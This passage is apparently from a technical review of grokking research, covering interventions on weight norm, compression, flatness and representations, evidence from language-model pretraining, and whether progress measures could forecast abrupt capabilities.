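where $z_i$ is a projection of the network's final hidden vector, rescaled to length 1, and $\tau=0.1$. It pulls the vectors of a group together and pushes the others away.

Howe grouped pairs of numbers in three ways. The true structure groups pairs with the same sum, such as (3, 5) and (1, 7). The wrong structure groups pairs with the same difference, such as (5, 3) and (9, 7). The third grouping is random, with groups of the same sizes.

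The extra loss also raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To separate the effect of the norm from the effect of structure, Howe trained more networks without the extra loss but rescaled their weights at every step to match the norms of the true-structure runs.

| Training | Generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| True structure | 22 of 30 |
| Wrong structure | 14 of 15 |
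| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary, with the norms of the true-structure runs | 0 of 15 |

The norm therefore can't be what allowed the true-structure networks to generalise. The comparison with random groups shows that the content of the groups matters, since the loss had the same form. Howe attributes the wrong structure's success to its features, because differences need the same sines and cosines as sums, whereas a network can fit random groups only by memorising them.

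Howe concludes that the delay is the time a network needs to form the right structure, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. Ordinary training succeeded every time, so even the true structure didn't make generalisation more reliable. At the highest strength of the extra loss, the median run took 80% as long as ordinary training from the same starting weights. At the two lower strengths, it took about 20% longer. Random groups also give the network a second task that conflicts with the first, which ordinary training does not. The failure with random groups shows that an unsuitable representation can block generalisation, but not that the lack of a suitable one causes the usual delay.

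*What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), a follow-up paper, has better evidence. Howe used the extra loss only to pull together swapped pairs, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3). All 15 networks generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner than ordinary ones. Their norm peaked at about 103, compared with 57 in ordinary training. A larger norm normally slows grokking, so the norm can't explain why these networks were faster. But the extra loss, like ready-made circles, supplies part of the rule, because swapped pairs have the same answer.

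The timing of the true-structure loss also mattered. When Howe applied it for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, again 2.7 times sooner. When it stayed on throughout training, eight of ten generalised and the typical speed-up was only 1.25. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1, so 2,000 epochs of the loss helped more at the start of training than later.

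Howe also tested whether random groups fail only because they have no pattern. Each new group contained pairs with the same tens digits, such as (23, 48) and (27, 41). This pattern is easy to learn, but it doesn't suit the periodic features of the Fourier circuit. Only 1 of 15 networks generalised.

### Holding the norm fixed

In the first paper, Howe also fixed the norm at 45 by rescaling the weights after every step. All ten networks generalised, a median of 8.6 times sooner than in ordinary training. Training still included the true-structure loss, so the speedup may not be an effect of the norm alone.

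In the follow-up paper, Howe made the missing comparison by training networks with and without the true-structure loss at fixed norms from 35 to 70, using three runs for each value. At a norm of about 45, networks without the extra loss generalised as quickly as those with it, so the low norm was enough to produce the speed. At higher norms, each increase of 10 made ordinary training at least 31 times slower, but training with the true-structure loss only 1.22 times slower. Below about 40, ordinary training was faster.

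Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, show how misleading a correlation can be here. In ordinary training on a given task with a given weight decay, their networks always generalised at nearly the same norm. It varied by only 1–2% as the share of pairs used for training went from 30% to 65%. This suggests a threshold that the norm has to reach. But when they held the norm at levels from 15% below that value to 15% above it, the networks generalised at all of them, after a time that grew as

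$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the fixed norm divided by the usual one. In networks without attention, $\alpha$ was about 7.5, so a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the wait. In a transformer without layer normalisation, $\alpha$ was about 15. This agrees well with Howe's result: if 45 is the usual norm, an exponent of 15 makes training 28 times slower at 55.

The intervention has to last. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once, the norm drifted back and the time to generalise changed by no more than about 15%. The result is unlikely to be explained by a larger norm making each step smaller relative to the weights. A norm 10% higher reduces the relative step by only about 9%, and changing the learning rate affected the timing much less than changing the norm did.

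The norm therefore has a strong causal effect on the delay in these networks. But Howe's comparison shows that the size of this effect depends on which representation the training encourages, so the norm doesn't determine the delay by itself.

### Does compression cause generalisation?

Another proposed cause is compression, in which the network comes to use fewer directions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* measures it in the last hidden layer. If $p_k$ is the share of the hidden vectors' variation that lies along the $k$-th of $d$ principal directions, the normalised entropy is

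$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k\log p_k .$$

Entropy is 1 when the variation is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies in a single direction. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, entropy began to fall rapidly about 1,000 steps before test accuracy reached 99%.

When the networks generalised, their entropy ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 and averaged 0.609. The paper proposes that a network generalises once its entropy falls below this average, but some networks generalised while their entropy was still above it.

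To test for cause, the researchers replaced each hidden vector during training with a mix of 90% itself and 10% another example's vector. Ten networks trained this way generalised about 5,000 steps later than ten ordinary ones ($p=0.044$). That comparison didn't control the norm, but a larger version matched it to ordinary training. In that version, 28 of 30 networks generalised, and the average delay grew by about 8,300 steps ($p=0.00005$).

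The norm therefore doesn't explain the slowdown, but entropy may not either. If the other example is chosen at random, mixing multiplies the covariance of the hidden vectors by about $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ in every direction, so the shares $p_k$ and the entropy stay the same. Any change in entropy therefore comes from how training responds to the noise that mixing adds to the information the network uses to answer. The paper acknowledges that altered gradients and other side effects could contribute to the delay.

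Low entropy isn't enough for generalisation either. In a network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied compression in the weights instead. The effective rank of a matrix is $e^{-\sum_i s_i\log s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all its singular values. A matrix that acts equally strongly in ten directions, and not at all in others, has an effective rank of 10.

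In one experiment, 29 of 30 transformers trained on addition modulo 97 with weight decay 1.0 grokked. These 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the hidden layer's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, however late that was. After step 4,000, this rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked, but by only 15–23% in seven that never did. So fitting the training data under weight decay isn't enough to produce the large fall.

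Mehendale and Chopra then limited the rank from the start by writing a weight matrix as a product $AB$ with inner dimension $r$. Writing it as a product changes training even when $r$ is too large to limit the rank, so they compared the limited networks with unlimited ones of the same form. Each entry in the table covers five runs, and the step is averaged over the runs that grokked.

| Directions allowed | Limit on hidden-layer input weights | Limit on embeddings |
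|---|---|---|
| 128 (no limit) | 5 grokked, at step 14,100 | 5 grokked, at step 18,050 |
| 32 | 5, at 14,350 | 1, at 15,750 |
| 24 | 4, at 16,312 | 4, at 16,312 |
| 16 | 3, at 16,417 | none |
| 8 | 1, at 12,500 | none |

The finished networks need only about 13 directions in the hidden layer's input weights and 8 in the embeddings, so most of these limits are high enough to allow the solution. They still didn't reliably make grokking happen earlier. The results are noisy, since a limit of 24 on the embeddings worked better than 32, and averaging over successful runs ignores the failures. The comparison with unlimited products matters even more in a network without attention, where the product form alone made grokking seven to eight times faster. If the comparison had been with an ordinary network, low rank would have wrongly appeared to cause that improvement.

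The two papers draw opposite conclusions about compression, but their results are compatible because one studies hidden vectors and the other studies weights. If the inputs to a matrix span only ten dimensions, its outputs span at most ten, even if the matrix has rank 100. Hidden vectors can therefore become compressed while the weights stay high-rank.

The interventions also test different things. Mixing interferes with the hidden vectors throughout training, while a rank limit forces compression before the network has learned anything useful. A network may need to settle into a few particular directions, in which case both interventions would hurt. A rank limit reduces the number of directions without ensuring that they are the right ones, and a network that starts with more directions may have a better chance of finding those.

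The timings appear to conflict mostly because they refer to different points on the curves. The entropy paper dates the start of a rapid fall, whereas the 900-step figure refers to the steepest part of the fall in rank. The fall in rank began when test accuracy averaged 34%, about 1,900 steps before it reached 95%.

The architecture affects the timing as well. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that 87% of the total fall in embedding rank was complete when a transformer without layer normalisation generalised, compared with 25% in the same transformer with it. These figures come from few runs. They also measure the fall from the random starting weights, so they include the rank lost early on as weight decay removes those weights. Mehendale and Chopra found this early loss whether or not a network grokked.

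The order of events in the 29 transformers fits the circuit explanation better than the idea that low rank causes generalisation. Restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, so the Fourier circuit was already improving. Excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before that point, as the memorised part disappeared. At around the same time, the number of directions needed to reproduce the network's outputs to within 10% fell sharply in most of the weight matrices. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. Their rank limits support this for low-rank weights, but don't rule out that removing the memorised part helps cause grokking.

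### Flat networks that still fail to generalise

Some researchers have proposed that networks generalise because training finds a flat part of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

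$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 and 113, with nine values of $\rho$ and five random starts for each. None of the 180 networks trained without weight decay grokked, although they reached the flattest solutions in the study. Of the 200 networks trained with weight decay, with or without the search for flatness, 99% grokked. Adding the search to weight decay cut the number of epochs by up to a factor of four, but it saved less computation than that because each step needs an extra pass through the network.

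A small example shows why flatness can fail to identify the general rule. Each input has ten bits, the answer is the product of the first two, and there are 100 training examples. One network memorises the examples with a separate neuron for each. Another uses four neurons, one for each combination of the two relevant bits. In Harwani's construction, both networks have the same total curvature, 12 if the scale of the weights is 1. But the memorising network has a squared norm of 9,200 and the other has a squared norm of 16, so weight decay strongly favours the general rule.

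The memorising network is even the flatter of the two if we measure the largest curvature in any single direction, as Harwani's experiments did. Its total curvature is divided equally among 100 directions, with 0.12 in each. The other network has only 48 weights, so at least one direction must have a curvature of 0.25 or more.

These results are strong evidence that flatness isn't sufficient. They are weaker evidence against the claim of Han and colleagues (2025) that it is necessary, because whether the networks that generalised were flatter depends on the measure. In one-layer networks trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the largest curvature averaged 0.055 with weight decay and 0.002 with no regularisation, so the networks that generalised were sharper. On the relative measure that Han and colleagues used, they were flatter, averaging 9 compared with 48 for the unregularised networks. Harwani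 argues that this measure can change when a network merely becomes more confident.

Harwani limits the causal claim to modular arithmetic and full-batch training with AdamW, with or without the search for flatness. The result also doesn't refute explanations based on the local learning coefficient, because that coefficient can fall while curvature rises.

### The same features without the delay

Another way to test the role of features is to compare a network that groks with one that generalises promptly. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced both kinds by multiplying the starting weights by different factors while keeping the data, architecture and regularisation the same.

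On addition modulo 113, they measured how far each neuron's weights concentrate on one frequency. If $\tilde W_\nu$ are the Fourier coefficients of the weights, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_\nu |\tilde W_\nu|^4}{\left(\sum_\nu |\tilde W_\nu|^2\right)^2},$$

which is ½ for a neuron divided equally between the sine and cosine of one frequency. The average was 0.43 in networks that grokked and 0.53 in those that generalised promptly. Both kinds had learned Fourier features. Some of the prompt learners stored them more efficiently, since they kept their accuracy after losing more of their smallest weights, but this advantage disappeared with larger training batches.

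The final features therefore help explain why both kinds of network generalise, but not why one takes longer. The delay can still depend on when the features form, because a grokking network may reach the same features later. In modular addition, the Fourier features kept improving while test accuracy was flat.

The result was different on a second task, in which the network classified 16 × 16 grids of up and down arrows, a simple model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. Grokking and prompt networks both came to use the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows disagree. But during the plateau, the grokking network's link to energy didn't strengthen, and its weights moved almost straight towards zero, as they would under weight decay alone. Manning-Coe and colleagues tracked only energy and two versions of magnetisation, so they could have missed other progress. Still,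 for this task, the shrinking weight norm explains the delay better than gradual feature learning does.

The table compares the main predictions with the interventions that tested them.

| Account | Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Useful structure shortens the delay | Howe pulled swapped pairs together | All 15 networks generalised, typically 2.7 times sooner |
| Representation | Unsuitable structure blocks generalisation | Howe imposed random groups | None of 20 generalised |
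| Lazy to rich training | Steering the features early shortens the delay | Pracher and colleagues pulled the kernel towards a trained one | Networks needed about two thirds of the usual time |
| Circuit efficiency | With too little data, a network returns to memorising | Varma and colleagues removed training examples | Test accuracy collapsed |
| Weight norm | A larger norm lengthens the delay | Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed | The wait grew exponentially with the norm |
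| Compressed hidden vectors | Interfering with compression lengthens the delay | *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* mixed the vectors | Generalisation came about 8,300 steps later, but mixing also adds noise |
| Low-rank weights | Imposing low rank shortens the delay | Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank | No reliable speed-up, and many runs failed |
| Flatness | Flat solutions generalise | Harwani sought flatness without weight decay | None of 180 networks grokked |

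## Does the account hold beyond small arithmetic tasks?

Most of the evidence for circuit explanations comes from small networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. During pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word, it is usually trained on most of its text only once and learns many skills at the same time. Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images by enlarging the initial weights, but that doesn't show whether slowly forming circuits delay generalisation in ordinary training.

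### Combining two facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports a long grokking delay on a task that involves stored facts instead of arithmetic. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without first writing out "Michelle", the bridge between the two facts.

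The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on questions that combine two facts, but built these questions from only 95% of the facts. The other 5% were isolated facts, which the model saw only on their own.

The model fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new questions about the ordinary facts never passed 9.2%, and it needed about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of them right. It had still not learned to combine two isolated facts after two million steps.

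To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced individual hidden vectors with those from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass the bridge to the upper layers, which look up the second. The bridge was already present in the middle of the network when the model had just fitted its training data, but it had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as the model generalised, so the second lookup formed later than the first.

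Wang and colleagues attribute the change to circuit efficiency. The main run had 7.2 training questions for each ordinary fact, or about 274,000 in all. A memorising circuit has to store all of those answers plus the 40,000 facts, while the generalising circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Counting items is only a rough substitute for measuring weight norm, but stronger weight decay brought generalisation forward, as the explanation implies, and so did more questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

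Adding more entities while keeping the same number of questions per fact did not change the relative timing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. It is a smaller correction than it appears, because the two tasks differ in what extra data requires. The rule for modular addition needs the same weights however many examples there are, but here every new entity adds facts that both circuits have to store, so the balance between them stays the same.

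The circuit also explains the failure on isolated facts. To use a fact in the second step, the model needs a copy of it in the upper layers, but training doesn't push the model to store one there unless the fact appears as a second step. A comparison task, such as judging which of two entities is older, supports this explanation. The model looked up both facts in the lower layers at the same time, and after grokking it could compare isolated facts too. A generalising circuit can therefore answer unseen questions correctly but still fail on a whole class of inputs.

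### Does a late rise in accuracy mean a new circuit?

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of task in a transformer that shares weights across several layers. A fact stored once is available for both lookups, so the model can learn to combine isolated facts.

The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, the correct bridge began to appear in the middle layers for questions about isolated facts. The answers became reliably correct only after a million steps. As in the ordinary transformer, the first lookup worked long before the second did.

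He and colleagues then removed the delay by adding training questions that paired each isolated fact with an ordinary one, so that the model practised using the isolated fact in both positions. Within 300,000 steps, the model was answering the test questions, and every correct answer went through the correct bridge. On this evidence, the model builds its reasoning path early for facts it has practised combining, then spends the grokking delay extending that path to the other facts. This is still a circuit explanation of the delay, but the slow part is extending a circuit rather than building one.

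High accuracy can also arise without that path. When the extra questions used isolated facts only in the second step, test accuracy still rose late, but the correct answers no longer depended on the correct bridge appearing in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. Their method translates hidden vectors into words, so it could miss a bridge that the model encodes another way.

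The two kinds of model also behaved differently when trained further on 2,000 new facts. A model with the reasoning path could use a new fact in the first step almost at once. When it needed a new fact in the second step, it found the bridge but not the answer, and it took either another grokking phase or many more examples to learn to reach the answer. The fake-grokked model memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

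These results make an accuracy curve weaker evidence that a model has learned a particular circuit. They cover only transformers that share weights between layers, and He and colleagues tried few kinds of extra data because each run can take more than a million steps.

### Evidence from language-model pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry.

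Test accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many passages from the same field. Grokking happened at different times for different groups of passages. The model memorised some groups later than others, and accuracy on related test questions took longer to rise after it memorised these later groups.

The evidence for these delays is weaker than it looks from the curves. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which by itself makes each group's accuracy jump at about that time. "Memorised" is also imprecise here, because in single-pass training the loss on a passage can be low before the model has trained on it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Low loss on unseen text is a kind of generalisation.

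OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends its input to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Li and colleagues recorded which experts processed each passage. After the loss had levelled off, different passages took increasingly similar routes, and the routing became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with test accuracy (absolute values of 0.92 to 0.99), but the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of one run, so almost any steadily changing quantity could produce them. Nobody altered the routes to see whether accuracy changed. Li and colleagues also did not identify a circuit, and the routes don't show what the experts compute.

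Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues had no held-out set and that fine-tuning may have affected the results. They tested whether models with 35 to 130 million parameters preferred a grammatical sentence, such as one containing "this sketch", to an ungrammatical one containing "this sketches". To create a closer equivalent of a training and test split, they counted an example as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

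Accuracy reached 80% on exposed examples before unexposed ones for five of the six kinds of grammar that met the selection criteria. In the 60-million-parameter models, unexposed examples usually followed 100 to 900 steps later. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long lags. But phrases that appear in the text are probably more common and use more familiar words, so they may be easier for reasons other than exposure. Random splits don't control for that.

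As the models generalised, a few attention heads put more weight on the word that determines the correct form. These heads are plausibly part of a grammatical circuit, but Muckatira and colleagues didn't trace the rest of the circuit or test whether the models depended on those heads. The number of directions used to represent the grammatical contrast also rose after generalisation, so the compression seen with grokking in arithmetic isn't a general sign of grokking.

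### Modular addition inside a language model

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added the standard grokking task to pretraining. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of addition modulo 100. A hundred random words stood for the numbers, so the ordinary text contained no clue to the answers. They used half of the 10,000 number pairs for training and half for testing.

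Huang and colleagues found grokking only in the larger models and only when the examples were frequent. These models also contained more Fourier features. The researchers averaged the hidden vectors for each answer and counted the frequencies that each accounted for more than twice the variation expected if all frequencies contributed equally. Test accuracy was higher when there were more of these frequencies, and larger models developed them sooner. This is the closest match yet between a language model and the small transformers, although the researchers don't report removing the frequencies to check that the models used them for addition.

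However, the models saw the same addition examples repeatedly. At the highest frequency, each training batch contained about 1,000 of them, drawn from 5,000 training pairs, so a model would see each pair about 10,000 times in 50,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows that grokking can happen alongside ordinary language learning, but it still uses the small, repeated training set that produces grokking in other experiments.

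Huang and colleagues also found a different reason for late or failed learning: common tasks compete with rare ones for the same neurons. In a simplified linear model, they prove that a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the largest values of

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much its feature $j$ contributes to the answers. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has features of strength 1 and 0.25, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one feature of strength 1. The values are 0.9, 0.225 and 0.1. A network with room for two features spends both on the common task, even though it could represent the rare one.

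Training on common tasks can also erase what a network has just learned about a rare one. If each step on common data removes 2% of that learning, 82% is left after 10 steps and 13% after 100. To test this in OLMo models, Huang and colleagues used a second invented task, comparing two words in a hidden order. They kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in larger groups, further apart, and found that the models learned less well when the gaps were longer.

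They then measured the similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task. It stayed close to zero in a model with a billion parameters. In a model with 20 million, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. A positive average would, if anything, help the task, so the variation is better evidence of interference than the average.

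In this account, memory helps a model generalise, because the model has to retain rare examples for long enough to combine what they have in common. This differs from the circuit-competition account of grokking, in which the memorising circuit gets in the way of the general rule. The interference measurements come from the comparison task, so they don't show what determined the delay in modular addition. But they do show that a skill can appear late in a language model even when a completed fit to the training examples isn't what delays it.

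### Could progress measures give warning in a large model?

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treats abrupt changes as a safety problem because they make tests of unfinished models less informative. A model that lacks a capability when tested may gain it after a little more training. The overall loss gives little warning, because it can fall smoothly even when many skills appear abruptly at different times.

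A measure aimed at one skill shows the change more clearly than overall loss does. The survey's example is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures how much a model benefits from a longer context. This difference changes sharply while induction heads form, whereas the overall loss curve shows only a small bump. But it detects the change only as it happens, so a forecast would have to measure a part of the circuit that forms earlier.

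For copying, the component that attends to the previous word is such a part. Howe used it to forecast when copying would appear, with a stated margin of error, and tested the forecasts on new runs without adjusting the rule. The forecast window contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. The rule assumed a fixed gap of about 975 steps between the warning and copying. This assumption failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, copying typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the warning, so a warning at step 5,000 implies copying at about step 5,950. The proportional rule was correct in all five runs of a further test.

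Published language models provide only a partial check. In seven sets of checkpoints from three model families, the component appeared before copying. In one OLMo-2 model, the component was present after 1 billion training tokens, but copying was not present until the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion. Copying could have appeared at any point between the two, so these checkpoints are too far apart to test the proportional rule.

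Timing can also vary between runs of the same model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared Pythia language models that differed in size and random starting weights. The same capability appeared at different points in training. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never acquired it. The survey, by contrast, reports that when models learn things is largely consistent across random starting weights. The disagreement may be partly due to measurement, because the Pythia experiments tested single prompts, and averaging over many prompts would hide some of the variation.

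To use this approach on a large model, developers would need to know in advance which component precedes the capability they are worried about. They would also have to measure that component at closely spaced checkpoints, with a method that still works as the model changes internally. According to the survey, a probe fitted to one checkpoint gets worse at others as features drift, and different components can take over the same algorithm. Howe's measure partly avoids this by taking the strongest match among all the early attention heads instead of following one head.

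Developers would also need comparison runs in which the capability can't form, to measure how often the warning is false, and several successful runs to calibrate the timing. Howe could train dozens of small transformers, but at the largest scale even one extra run is very expensive. Developers could apply a calibration from small models to a large one only if the proportional rule also holds at that scale, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

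The hardest requirement is knowing what to look for. Howe limits the results to named capabilities whose precursors researchers already understand. The survey describes a method, POLCA, that doesn't require researchers to name capabilities in advance. It groups training examples whose losses fall at the same time to find concepts that a model learned abruptly. It can reveal a change that nobody had thought to measure, but only after the change has begun to affect the loss.
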